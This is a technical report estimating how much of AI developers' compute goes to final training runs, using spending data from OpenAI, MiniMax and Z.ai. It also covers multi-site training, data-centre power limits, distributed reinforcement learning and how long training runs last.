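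The documents include projections for the last quarter of the year, and the two-year assumption is a guess. If OpenAI had spread its research costs over three years, R&D compute would have been $6 billion. Sevilla and colleagues also cite a report that put 2024 spending on inference and hosting at $2.4 billion instead of $1.8 billion. The accounts Zitron published are compatible with all of these figures. They show $7.8 billion for research and development in 2024 and $2.65 billion for cost of revenue, and both lines include expenses other than compute.

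To estimate the cost of final runs, Epoch looked at the models OpenAI released or announced up to the end of March 2025, since a model usually comes out some months after its training. GPT-4.5 was by far the most expensive. Epoch estimated its cost from ranges for the size of the cluster, the length of the run and the rental price of an H100. The middle of each range gives a cost of about $390 million. If errors in the three inputs are independent, there is roughly an 80% chance that the true cost was between $200 million and $750 million.

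For the other models, Epoch estimated FLOP and converted them to dollars. At 40% utilisation and $2 an hour, a dollar of H100 time buys about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Epoch's range for GPT-4o is 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the middle of which would cost about $31 million. The remaining models (GPT-4o mini, the video generator Sora Turbo, the o-series of reasoning models and several updates of GPT-4o) together add only about $24 million at the middle of their ranges. However, the range for Sora Turbo spans a factor of 100 and reaches about $140 million, so the expected total is higher than the sum of the middle values.

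Epoch estimated that all the final runs cost roughly $500 million. Denain and Wu reuse that estimate and put the final runs at 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending, or $480 million. The other $4.5 billion paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI did not release. The 9.6% share is uncertain because GPT-4.5 accounts for most of the $480 million and its cost is uncertain. If GPT-4.5 cost $200 million, final runs took about 6% of R&D compute spending, and if it cost $750 million, they took about 17%.

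### MiniMax and Z.ai

MiniMax and Z.ai can be compared with OpenAI to check whether its 2024 split was an exception. Both companies disclosed their R&D compute spending in filings when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange, and most of their models are public. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. Over the period they studied, MiniMax spent $141 million on R&D compute and Z.ai spent $216 million, compared with OpenAI's $5 billion.

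The method again compares a year of spending with the models released about one quarter later. For MiniMax, Denain and Wu set spending from October 2024 to September 2025 against the models of 2025. For Z.ai, they set spending from July 2024 to June 2025 against models released from October 2024 to September 2025. They then convert each model's training compute to dollars:

**cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour**

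A pre-training run of 10²⁴ FLOP on H800s, at 25% utilisation and $2 an hour, takes about 1.1 million chip-hours and costs $2.2 million. Both utilisation and price are uncertain. At 35% utilisation and $1.50 an hour the same run costs $1.2 million, and at 15% and $3 it costs $5.6 million. Denain and Wu draw utilisation and price from such ranges 50,000 times to see how far the result could vary. Each draw uses one price for all models and one utilisation for each kind of training, so errors for different models do not cancel out. They do this because they think market conditions affect every model in the period alike.

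The ranges for pre-training utilisation and price alone would give Z.ai's 12.3% a 90% interval of roughly 6% to 25%. That interval extends above the central estimate for MiniMax, so the difference between the two companies may not be real.

The MiniMax figure also depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu estimate that it cost between $5 million and $51 million, with a median of $18 million, or about 40% of the company's training spending in 2025. They find this plausible because the Hailuo products brought in a third of MiniMax's revenue. Without the Hailuo models, final runs' share of the R&D total falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. That is a lower bound on the share for MiniMax's other models, because the total still includes research on Hailuo.

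Both totals for R&D compute spending may be too low, which would overstate the share that went to final runs. Z.ai's disclosed spending covers fees to outside compute services but not the hardware it owns, although it appears to do most of its research on rented machines. Epoch has published two figures for MiniMax that are hard to reconcile. Denain and Wu give $141 million for the twelve months to September 2025, but a breakdown of company expenses gives $142 million for only the last nine of those months. Both can be right only if MiniMax spent almost nothing on R&D compute in the last three months of 2024. If it spent $30 million in those months, the share of final runs would be about 19%.

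These are shares of dollars, not of FLOP. Dollars are more useful for dividing up a fleet, because rent pays for chip-hours whether or not the chips are busy. Dollar shares still don't match shares of chip-hours exactly, since an hour on an old chip costs less than an hour on a new one. Inefficient experiments raise the final run's share of the FLOP above its share of chip-hours, but heavy reinforcement learning within the run lowers its share of the FLOP. If a run spent a fifth of its chip-hours on reinforcement learning at 5% utilisation and the rest on pre-training at 40%, its average utilisation would be 33%.

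Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments, because they can learn from published results, copy ideas that others have tested or train on the output of better models. MiniMax's share fits that expectation, but Z.ai's does not. They consider the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and the intervals are so wide. For a developer that discloses nothing, these cases support an estimate not much more precise than a share between 5% and 25%.

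### Why earlier estimates were higher

Earlier work attributed a larger share of the total to final runs. In a 2024 study of training costs, Cottier and colleagues estimated that the total compute for developing a model is 1.2 to 4 times that of its final run, which would make the final run 25% to 83% of the total. The shares from Denain and Wu correspond to ratios of about 4.4 for MiniMax, 8 for Z.ai and 10 for OpenAI.

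Much of this disagreement comes from differences in what the ratios include. The range of 1.2 to 4 describes the development of one model. Denain and Wu divide by everything a company spent on R&D compute, including basic research, abandoned models and early work on the next generation. It is hard to divide that total among particular models. When Sevilla and colleagues tried to estimate GPT-5's development cost, they found "no conceptually clean way" to assign it a part of OpenAI's R&D spending. They could not say, for instance, whether to count failed experiments or work on the earlier reasoning models o1 and o3.

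OpenAI's accounting separates $3 billion of "training" compute from $2 billion of "research" compute. If only the training compute went into particular models, leaving out the research lowers the ratio from about 10 to about 6. The $3 billion still includes spending on models that OpenAI never released and some work on later ones, so a narrower definition might lower the ratio to 4, though nobody outside OpenAI can check.

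The difference in definition is the better-supported explanation. The ratio may also have risen over time, as developers acquired more chips and tried more ideas before each large run, but the evidence for this is weak. Each of the three shares covers a single year at a single company, so they can't show a trend. Epoch AI notes that the compute of the largest language-model runs had been growing four- to fivefold a year, about as fast as OpenAI's total capacity, though data on closed models is limited after early 2025. If runs and fleets grow at the same pace, the final run's share stays about constant.

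In their 2025 forecast of how many models will exceed regulatory compute thresholds, Kumar and Manning assumed that 40% of all AI compute goes to training models that developers release. That is harder to reconcile with the spending data. At OpenAI in 2024, final runs took 7% of all compute spending, including inference. If final runs kept the same share of R&D in 2025, when about half of OpenAI's compute served users, they took a little under 5% of the total. The growth of inference would account for this drop.

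The five best-equipped AI labs probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If they spent 7% of their compute on final runs, those runs would use at most 3.5% of the world total. For final runs to use 40% of the total, everyone else would have to spend about three-quarters of their compute on training models for release. Epoch's list of likely other uses includes smaller language-model developers, services that run open models, recommender systems, and image, video and biology models. Some of these do a lot of training, but probably not that much. An assumption of 40% would be easier to defend if it covered all research and training at the leading labs, since R&D took between half and three-quarters of OpenAI's compute.

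The forecast also uses a "largest model share", the part of a year's total training compute that goes to the single largest model. An estimate of one run's compute needs some such step, because even a small share for final runs usually covers several models. At OpenAI, GPT-4.5 accounted for about 80% of the estimated spending on final runs. At MiniMax, Hailuo 02 accounted for about 40%. Multiplying the shares gives the part of all compute spending that went to the largest run:

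OpenAI, 2024: 74% for R&D × 9.6% for final runs × 80% for GPT-4.5 ≈ 6%

MiniMax, 2025: 79% for R&D × 22.6% for final runs × 40% for Hailuo 02 ≈ 7%

A year of compute at either company's average rate was therefore about 15 times the compute of its largest run. The ratios are similar partly by coincidence, because MiniMax spent relatively more on final runs but divided that money more evenly among its models.

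Kumar and Manning define the largest model's share of training compute across all developers worldwide, so it should be far smaller than the share within one company. OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. A run that took 4% to 6% of OpenAI's compute for the year would use between 0.4% and 0.9% of the world total. If training took 40% of all AI compute, that run would account for only about 1% to 2% of training compute. A forecast that gave the largest model a fifth of all training compute would exaggerate that model's compute, perhaps by ten times or more.

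### What counts as part of the run

Defining the final run more broadly raises its compute and lowers the overstatement factor. The table starts with the invented company's final run alone and adds one item at a time. The company's annual bound is 1.25 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and the sizes are assumed for illustration.

| What the total includes | Total compute | Overstatement factor |
|---|---|---|
| The final run alone | 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 50 |
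| The run and its synthetic data | 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 40 |
| The run and an abandoned attempt half its size | 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 33 |
| The run and a teacher model trained with twice its compute | 7.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 17 |
| All the company's research compute | 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 9 |

In this example, generating the synthetic data takes as many chip-hours as the training run itself. It adds only a quarter to the run's FLOP, because the chips run at 10% utilisation during generation and 40% during training.

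The European Commission's guidelines count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, so the company would report a figure closer to 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP than to the compute of the run alone. The total usually excludes abandoned runs, because a failed run that only taught engineers to choose different settings is exempt as an experiment. The exemption would not apply if the company continued training from the failed run's parameters, because the earlier compute would then have contributed directly to the model.

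In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger, more capable one, called the teacher. The rule on synthetic data covers the compute used to generate private training data with the teacher, but by itself it doesn't cover the compute used to train the teacher, which can be much larger. If a developer counted the teacher's training toward each smaller model made from it, each total might be reasonable, but their sum would include the same compute several times and could exceed what the company's chips could do. Denain and Wu avoid a related problem by counting a base model once when a company releases both it and a fine-tuned version.

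The last row includes all 200,000 chips that the company uses for research, with experiments running at 20% utilisation. Even with this definition, the annual bound is nine times the total. Spending data for OpenAI give a similar limit. R&D accounted for 74% of its compute bill in 2024, so even if all of that year's research counted as part of the run, the bill would be at least about 1.4 times the cost of the run.

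Broader definitions also lengthen the period that a bound has to cover. The matched bound covers only the duration of the run, but a developer may have generated the synthetic data months earlier. If the invented company trained its teacher the year before, the bound would also have to include that year's chips. Otherwise a truthful total could appear too high for the fleet.

The teacher model may belong to another company. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's claim that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude models to train its own. Those exchanges ran on chips controlled by Anthropic or its cloud partners, so a bound based on MiniMax's hardware would not include their compute. The amount was probably small. If each exchange had 5,000 tokens and the Claude model had 100 billion active parameters, the exchanges would have required about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP in total,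 or what a single H100 does in a year at 40% utilisation.

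## How many chips can train one model together

A developer that reserves half its chips for research may not be able to use all of those chips in one training run. Chips in a pre-training run must exchange results every few seconds or less, and the links between them get slower and carry less data as the distance grows. The number of chips that can usefully join a run depends on how the developer divides the model and the training text among them.

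Chips training one model have to exchange data for two reasons. A model with hundreds of billions of parameters does not fit in one chip's memory, so each chip holds a part of it and passes intermediate results to the others. Chips that train on different texts also have to combine their results into one set of changes to the parameters. Developers combine several ways of dividing the work, called forms of parallelism.

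| Form of parallelism | What each chip or group of chips gets | What it exchanges | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor | Part of each large multiplication | Partial results | Several times per layer |
| Expert | Some of the model's experts | Intermediate results for each token | In every layer with experts |
| Context | Part of a long text | Data about the rest of the text | In every layer |
| Pipeline | A few consecutive layers | The output of its last layer, and corrections on the way back | For every small batch of text |
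| Data | A share of the training text | Gradients | Once per update |

A mixture-of-experts model saves computation by sending each token through only a few of the alternative blocks, called experts, within a layer. Gradients are numbers the developer's software uses to work out how to change each parameter.

Tensor, expert and context parallelism need constant high-speed exchanges, so developers keep them among chips that are close together. Data and pipeline parallelism work better over long distances, but data parallelism's traffic per update depends on the number of parameters, while a pipeline's depends on the amount of text. For a layer with 1.6 billion parameters that represents each token by 10,000 numbers, data parallelism exchanges 1.6 billion gradients once per update, however much text the update covers. A pipeline that crosses the link after this layer sends 80 million numbers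 forward for each text of 8,000 tokens, and as many back.

### Batch size, latency and failures

Data parallelism travels well but can't expand forever. All the copies of the model together process one batch of text per update, so there is little use in having more copies than the batch has texts. A developer can enlarge the batch, but beyond a certain point, the critical batch size, more text barely improves each update. Li, Golden and colleagues (2026), in *ScaleAcross Explorer*, a paper from Meta and Harvard, put this point at tens of millions of tokens for recent language models. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used batches of up to 63 million tokens, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*

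A batch of that size holds about 7,700 texts of 8,192 tokens. With 100,000 chips, each copy of the model would have to occupy at least 13 of them, and with a million chips, at least 130. Runs on more chips therefore depend more on the forms of parallelism that need fast links. The critical batch size seems to grow roughly as the square root of the amount of training text, so the longest runs can use somewhat larger batches.

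Adding chips also shortens each update, but it doesn't reduce the time signals take to travel between chips. Light takes about a millisecond to travel 200 km through optical fibre. A 20-millisecond delay hardly matters if an update takes five seconds, but it would add 10% to a 0.2-second update unless the chips could do other work during the delay.

Chip failures also limit the size of a training run, because in a conventional run every chip waits for all the others. Google researchers simulated this effect in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). They assumed that each chip fails once a year on average, which means a failure every three and a half minutes among 150,000 chips and every 13 seconds among 2.4 million. After each failure, the run needs tens of seconds to reconfigure without the affected chips. In the simulation, the share of time spent on useful work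 fell from 88% with 150,000 chips to 69% with 600,000 and 40% with 2.4 million.

The simulation's assumed failure rate is high. If the 16,000 GPUs that trained Llama 3 had one failure every three hours, each GPU failed about once every five and a half years on average. At that rate, 2.4 million chips would fail about as often as 440,000 do in the simulation, and useful time would be between 69% and 80%. That loss is still noticeable, and the fleet bound for a company with millions of chips doesn't account for it.

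### Meta's runs across several buildings

Li and colleagues give an unusually detailed account of large production runs that span buildings. Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs in one building. From Llama 4 on, it ran jobs on more than 100,000 GPUs, which no longer fitted in one building. (A later section compares Llama 4's compute with Meta's fleet.)

Each building contains several zones, and Meta assigns the forms of parallelism by the distance between GPUs. Tensor, context and expert parallelism stay within a zone, pipeline parallelism runs between zones, and data parallelism runs between buildings. The GPUs exchange the gradients of one layer while they are still calculating those of the next, so most of the traffic between buildings doesn't delay training.

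Links between buildings have much less bandwidth than those inside them. An oversubscription ratio of 1:8 means the links can carry only an eighth of the traffic that the machines behind them could send at once. In Meta's production runs, the ratio was between about 1:3 and 1:8. 99% of messages arrived within 40 microseconds inside a building and within 85 microseconds between buildings. Only 11.3% of traffic crossed between buildings. Li and colleagues report that these jobs have run with high GPU utilisation and a stable network since the pre-training of Llama 4.

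To test longer distances and lower bandwidth, the researchers connected clusters of H100s through spools of fibre up to 500 km long. They reduced the bandwidth by taking links out of service. With 16 of the 48 links between two clusters left, the ratio was 1:4, and with four left it was 1:16. They ran some of the tests on a separate research cluster of 64 H100s.

The effect of thinner links depended on the model:

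- For a model with 17 billion parameters and no experts, it made little difference up to a ratio of 1:4 whether data or pipeline parallelism crossed the long link. At 1:16, an update took 28% less time with data parallelism across the link. That was with a large batch. When they halved the batch the advantage disappeared, and with still smaller batches pipeline parallelism was faster.
- For a mixture-of-experts model with 40 billion parameters and 128 experts, the result was the opposite. At 1:16, an update took 49% less time with pipeline parallelism across the link, because each additional expert adds gradients that data parallelism has to exchange.

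Settings that work well inside a building can therefore work poorly over a low-bandwidth link. Li and colleagues also wrote a program that searches for better settings. On the lowest-bandwidth links tested, each update of the mixture-of-experts model took 2.2 times as long with Meta's usual production settings as with the settings the program chose. For the other model, each update took 2.8 times as long.

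These tests used at most 128 GPUs. For larger jobs, the paper uses a network simulator that Meta also uses in production. In a simulation of the 100,000-GPU job, the program could improve on Meta's settings by only 1% to 8%. Raising the delay between buildings from 50 microseconds to 1 millisecond made each update take 7% longer with data parallelism across the link and 10% longer with pipeline parallelism. When the network also lost one packet in 5,000, the same increase in delay made updates take 30% and 93% longer, respectively. Packet loss matters for runs that span regions, because Meta loses packets more than 20 times as often between regions as inside a building.

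A single training run can therefore span buildings a few tens of kilometres apart with a modest loss of speed, if the company has laid enough fibre between them.

### What a single site can power

Electricity limits how many chips a company can put in one place. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Amazon's campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest in November, with about 1,037 megawatts for computing equipment. SpaceX's Colossus 2 follows with 946 megawatts and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, with 824. Such estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time, so the order is uncertain. Another Epoch AI figure for Colossus 2, 1,246 megawatts, would put it first. At 1,450 watts each, New Carlisle's 1,037 megawatts would supply about 715,000 H100s.

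The largest site under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028. Building much larger sites is difficult. The head of NextEra, the largest US utility, has said that some sites could readily support one gigawatt but that five gigawatts would "take some work". Applications to connect loads above 200 megawatts to the grid take over four and a half years. Pilz and colleagues found that the power needs of leading AI supercomputers doubled every year from 2019 to 2025. If that continued, the leading one would need 9 gigawatts by 2030. They consider power the most likely obstacle to that growth.

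Li and colleagues write that such constraints prevent single sites from supporting hundreds of thousands of GPUs in one synchronised run. Sites with that many chips already exist, but a company may split a site among many jobs, and Epoch AI warns against assuming that a whole data centre is used for one run.

Developers differ in how much of their compute is in one place. For each developer, the table compares the compute it could use at the end of 2025 with its largest site in Epoch AI's records at the time, both in H100e.

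| Developer | Compute available | Largest site | Share at that site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | New Albany, Ohio: 210,000 | 13% |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Fairwater Atlanta: 370,000 | 21% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | New Carlisle: 470,000 | 39% |
| xAI | 0.55 million | Colossus 1 or 2: 280,000 each | 51% |

The developer may not have been able to use the site's whole capacity. OpenAI shares Fairwater Atlanta with Microsoft, for example, and Google's other businesses may use part of New Albany. Epoch's records are also incomplete and may omit a larger Google site. Still, New Albany held only about 4% of Google's 4.98 million H100e. If Google had confined a run to that site, this alone would have made a bound based on its whole fleet at least 24 times too high, assuming equal utilisation. For xAI, the same calculation gives a factor of two.

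These proportions will shift as companies build. OpenAI's Stargate plans, for example, total more than 9 gigawatts across seven US sites, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. The largest site would have 2.2 gigawatts, about a quarter of the total.

### Slack at the largest sites

Even one site has usually been more than large enough for the biggest training run of its time. Pilz and colleagues compared the leading company-owned AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025 with the speed that the largest known training runs required, which they calculated by dividing each run's compute by its duration and an assumed utilisation of 40%. The leading supercomputer was consistently about ten times as fast as necessary.

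Part of that factor comes from the choice of precision. Pilz and colleagues had no data on the number formats the runs used, so for each supercomputer they took the highest speed in 32-, 16- or 8-bit arithmetic, which for an H100 is double the 16-bit speed. If the largest runs on this generation of chips used 16-bit numbers, the supercomputers were about five times as fast as necessary, not ten. The same correction applies to the A100, the chip before the H100, because its fast 8-bit mode handles only whole numbers and was of little use for training. It doesn't apply to the V100, the most common chip in these systems until 2021, because the V100 has no faster 8-bit mode. With this correction, the factor may have shrunk over the period from around ten to around five, though the data are too sparse to establish a trend.

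A rough update for 2026 gives similar numbers. The largest training run with a public estimate, xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the New Carlisle campus had the equivalent of roughly 700,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. Finishing a run of that size in 100 days at 40% utilisation would take about 146,000 H100s at 16-bit precision or 73,000 at 8-bit. The campus therefore had about 4.8 times the necessary capacity at 16-bit, or 9.6 times at 8-bit. But Grok 4 came out in 2025, and developers have probably done larger runs since without publishing their compute, so the true ratios are likely smaller.

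Idle capacity explains at most part of the remaining factor of five. The company with the largest supercomputer often doesn't do the largest training run, and a run that ends when a new site opens must have started on older hardware. Companies also use their largest sites for experiments and inference.

Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta, as of December 2025, could do 23 runs the size of GPT-4's every month, or about 70 in the 90 to 100 days that the original took. The calculation uses 16-bit speed throughout, which avoids the 8-bit problem. But OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and most of the factor of 70 reflects how much data centres have grown since, so the figure is a poor guide to how much of the site a current model needs. Lee expected Colossus 2 to more than double Fairwater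 Atlanta's monthly number by the end of 2026, and Fairwater Wisconsin to reach over 225 runs a month by the end of 2027.

### Runs that span regions

Some developers have already trained a single model across several sites, and Glenn K. Lockwood's *Multicluster training* collects public statements about this. Google trained the first Gemini models at several sites, with data parallelism between groups of 4,096 TPUs. OpenAI has confirmed that it used more than one cluster for GPT-4.5. Microsoft has built a network between its AI data centres with a capacity of up to 400 terabits per second, so that one training job can use several regions.

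To measure how much distance slows training, Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion parameters on 3,072 GPUs, first in one data centre in Chicago and then with half of the GPUs in Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km away. A message took 21 milliseconds to travel between the sites and back. To save bandwidth, the GPUs at each site combined their gradients before exchanging the result with the other site. The divided run was over 96% as fast as the single-site run, and utilisation fell from 51% to 49%.

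The test was encouraging but small. A run with a hundred times as many GPUs and the same batch size would have far less time per update to hide the same delay, and would have to send the same amount of gradient data more often. Keeping 96% of the speed would then require a larger batch or much more bandwidth.

Epoch AI calculated what a far larger run would need, using a hypothetical 10-gigawatt system spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would be next to a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and 4,800 km of fibre would connect the sites. Together they would hold about 3.7 million GPUs. At 30% utilisation, these could do 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about 100 days, a hundred times the compute used to train Grok 4.

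The calculation proceeds in four steps:

1. The imagined model has 72 trillion parameters, of which 4 trillion are active for each token, and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens.
2. With batches of 1.1 billion tokens, the run makes about 1.8 million updates. To finish in 100 days, each can take 4.8 seconds.
3. The sites exchange gradients after every update. The signal needs 24 milliseconds for the 4,800 km. With a connection of 6 petabits per second between neighbouring sites, the whole exchange takes about 220 milliseconds.
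4. Even if the GPUs did nothing during the exchange, the run would be less than 5% longer, or at most five days.

A connection of 6 petabits per second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large undersea cable between the United States and Europe. But Epoch AI estimates the cost of the network at $410 million, compared with about $90 billion for the buildings and $150 billion for the servers.

The batch size is the weakest part of the design. Epoch extrapolated it from published experiments, and it is 17 times the largest batch that DeepSeek-V3 used. If batches above 200 million tokens brought no benefit, the run would need 10 million updates of less than 0.9 seconds each, and the same gradient exchange would lengthen training by as much as a quarter. More bandwidth or exchanging gradients during the calculation would recover some of that time. Failures could waste more time than communication.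 In the Google simulation, a synchronised run of 2.4 million chips lost 60% of its time to them, and this run would use 3.7 million.

Epoch AI concludes that distributed runs of this size are feasible but that companies will prefer large single campuses as long as they can get the power. A single campus has fewer links that can fail, needs simpler software, and lets developers use future training methods that need more communication. Companies would split a run across several sites mainly when it needs around 10 gigawatts or more.

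A strict upper limit on the size of a training run should therefore count the chips at all of a company's sites. The share of chips at the largest site is a better guide to the likely size of a run, but even that estimate can be too low, as Google's and OpenAI's runs show.

### Different chips in the same run

A count in H100e adds up chips of different ages and designs as if they could all work together. In a conventional run that mixed them, the faster chips would wait for the slower ones unless the developer gave each group a share of the work that matched its speed. Li and colleagues leave runs on several generations of chips to future work.

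Google DeepMind has tested a method, Decoupled DiLoCo, that keeps a slow or broken group of chips from stopping the others. Each group, called a learner, trains its own copy of the model on its own text. Now and then it sends the accumulated changes in part of its parameters to a central program, which merges the changes from several learners and returns the result without waiting for the rest. The program gives more weight to learners that have processed more text.

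*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), an announcement of the training method of that name, reports that DeepMind used it to train a model with 12 billion parameters across four US regions over links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second. In simulations with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for ordinary data parallelism. DeepMind also combined two generations of TPU, the v5p and the v6e, in one run and matched the quality of runs on a single type. In a separate comparison, the method averaged 64.1% accuracy on a set of benchmarks, and conventional training averaged 64.4%.

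The method also reduces the damage from failures. When the Google researchers divided their simulated 2.4 million chips among 16 learners, useful time rose from 40% to 86%. But they physically used only thousands of chips, and a 12-billion-parameter model is small by current standards. Douillard considers the method practical for production, but Meta's engineers so far accept only techniques that are mathematically equivalent to training in one cluster. They plan to consider alternatives like this one once those are ready for production.

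If the method works equally well for the largest models, a company could add older chips and remote sites to a run that would otherwise leave them out. Google would gain the most because it has many sites and several generations of TPU. Combining its TPUs with its Nvidia chips (1.2 million H100e) would presumably be harder, since the two run different low-level software.

### Reinforcement learning across sites

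Having all the chips at one site matters much less in reinforcement learning, which consists of two jobs. One group of chips, the trainer, updates the parameters and needs fast links like those of a pre-training run. Other chips, in small independent groups, generate attempts at the training tasks and send them to the trainer as text, which takes very little bandwidth. The only large transfer occurs when the trainer sends the updated parameters to these groups.

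Cursor, which makes programming software, used this arrangement in production for its coding model Composer 2, a further-trained version of the trillion-parameter open model Kimi K2.5. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the reinforcement learning used GPUs in three regions, and clusters in the United States and Europe generated the attempts. CPUs in four regions ran the simulated computers on which the model practised. After every step, the trainer uploaded its changes to the model to cloud storage and each cluster downloaded them, so the clusters needed no direct connection to the trainer.

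The uploads were small because reinforcement learning changes most parameters too little to alter their rounded values. Fireworks AI, which generated the attempts for Cursor, gives figures for a sample run in *Frontier RL is cheaper than you think*. The full model occupied 1,024 GiB (about 1.1 trillion bytes), while the average update was 20.3 GiB, or 2% of that. Over a link of 10 gigabits per second, the full model would take about 15 minutes to send and the update about 17 seconds. Fireworks AI has an interest in presenting this service as practical because it sells it, but Cursor's own report also describes small updates, of a few gigabytes.

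Remote chips work with a slightly outdated copy of the model. By the time an attempt reaches the trainer, the trainer may have updated the parameters several times, and the model learns less well if the gap becomes too large. Two other papers tested ways to manage this delay. *ECHO-2* (2026) lets the developer limit how outdated the copy may be. In experiments with models of 4 to 32 billion parameters and several kinds of remote chips, it lowered costs while the models learned about as well as with strong existing methods. *AuroraRL* (2026) reports no loss of accuracy with GPUs in different regions.

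By contrast, the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which documents two other language models, describes separate groups of GPUs for training and generation on one fast network. The trainer sends new parameters directly to the memory of the other GPUs, and generation pauses during each update so that no single step mixes two versions of the model. The pause wastes little time when the transfer is quick, but would waste more over a long-distance link.

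Reinforcement learning removes much of the reason to discount chips at other sites when bounding training compute. However, chips generating text run at low utilisation, so each adds fewer FLOP than a chip used for pre-training. A million H100s around the world, running at 5% utilisation for 90 days, would contribute about 3.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as much as 125,000 H100s pre-training at 40% utilisation for the same time.

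## How long training runs last

These calculations assume a training run of 90 days, and that assumption affects a fleet bound as much as the number of chips does. Assuming a full year instead would make the bound about four times as high. By comparison, the 90% range for the number of chips available to Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 spans a factor of 2.5.

Epoch AI estimates that the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 1.5. The sample is 38 models that were among the five largest by training compute when they came out. Across notable models of all kinds, including vision and game-playing systems, Epoch AI finds slower growth of 1.2-fold a year since 2010. Its list of durations includes most of the best-known large runs:

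| Model | Published | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 15 days |
| Gopher | December 2021 | 38 days |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 64 days |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 95 days |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 100 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 89 days |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 90 days |

All the growth in this list came before 2023. The runs from GPT-4 to Grok 3 lasted between 89 and 100 days. If run length had grown 1.4-fold a year, it would have nearly doubled between GPT-4 and Grok 3.

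Some smaller runs took longer. Falcon-180B, from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, trained for 180 days in 2023 with about a fifth of GPT-4's compute. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) estimates 215 days for a model with 40 billion parameters, trained on a public cluster that later opened to other users. A developer with few chips can partly compensate by training for longer.

### The longest run worth doing

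A developer that starts a training run is more or less committed to the chips and methods available that day. In *The longest training run*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) asked how long a run should be if it has to finish by a fixed date *T*. Starting earlier gives the chips more time to run, but waiting lets the developer buy better chips for the same money and use better algorithms.

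Suppose that these improvements together multiply what a dollar of computing achieves by e^g every year. A run of *L* years starts at *T* − *L*, so its output is proportional to its length times the quality of chips and algorithms at that moment:

**output ∝ L × e^(g(T − L)) ∝ L × e^(−gL)**

The slope of this curve is e^(−gL) × (1 − gL), which is zero at **L = 1/g**. Starting a day earlier gains more from the extra training time than it loses in quality if the run is shorter than 1/g, and loses more than it gains if the run is longer.

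For its current estimate of the limit, Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve 3-fold a year and that the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.35-fold a year. The rate *g* is the sum of the natural logarithms of these two factors, 1.10 + 0.30 = 1.40. The limit is 1/*g* years, or 8.6 months, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. If training times kept growing 1.4-fold a year, frontier runs would reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

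Algorithms make up almost four-fifths of *g*, so the result depends mostly on how fast they improve. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency: 2.8-fold (the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months), threefold, and fourfold, which is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. These estimates put the limit between 7 and 9 months.

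The peak of the curve is broad, however. With Epoch AI's rates, a 90-day run achieves 66% of the best output, six-month and one-year runs both achieve 94%, and a two-year run achieves less than half. The argument is therefore much stronger against a two-year run than against a one-year run. It is also about the quality of the model, while a fleet bound is a limit only on FLOP. A developer that wanted the most FLOP for its money, and didn't care about algorithms, would have to consider only chip progress and could train for more than three years.

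Sevilla and colleagues also considered cases in which the developer's budget grows. In 2022 they assumed that budgets grew 2.8-fold a year. They also used a lower rate of improvement for algorithms, about 1.7-fold a year, and a slightly lower one for chips.

| What improves over time | Longest useful run |
|---|---|
| Chips | 3.6 years |
| Chips and algorithms | 1.2 years |
| Chips and budgets | 9.1 months |
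| Chips, algorithms and budgets | 6.5 months |
| The same, but the developer can add chips during the run | 10.2 months |

A growing budget is a reason to wait, since a developer that starts later can afford more chips. This reason is much weaker if the developer can add chips during a run, but some of it remains because the added chips have to work with the algorithms chosen at the start. Sevilla and colleagues added a formula for this case in May 2026. Epoch AI's figure of 8.6 months does not account for growing budgets. Using the formula with Epoch AI's newer rates for chips and algorithms and the 2022 rate for budgets gives about 6.6 months.

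The estimate also needs a correction in the opposite direction, because developers do improve their methods during a run. Arcee, a US developer of open models, trained its largest model on 2,048 of Nvidia's B300 GPUs. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the team upgraded its software partway through, for a speed-up of roughly 5%. It also introduced a new way of mixing documents for the last phase of pre-training, because the method had worked so well in tests that the team didn't want to save it for the next model. If a developer could adopt half of all algorithmic progress during a run, the best length would rise from 8.6 to about 11 months. But a model's basic design is much harder to change once training has begun.

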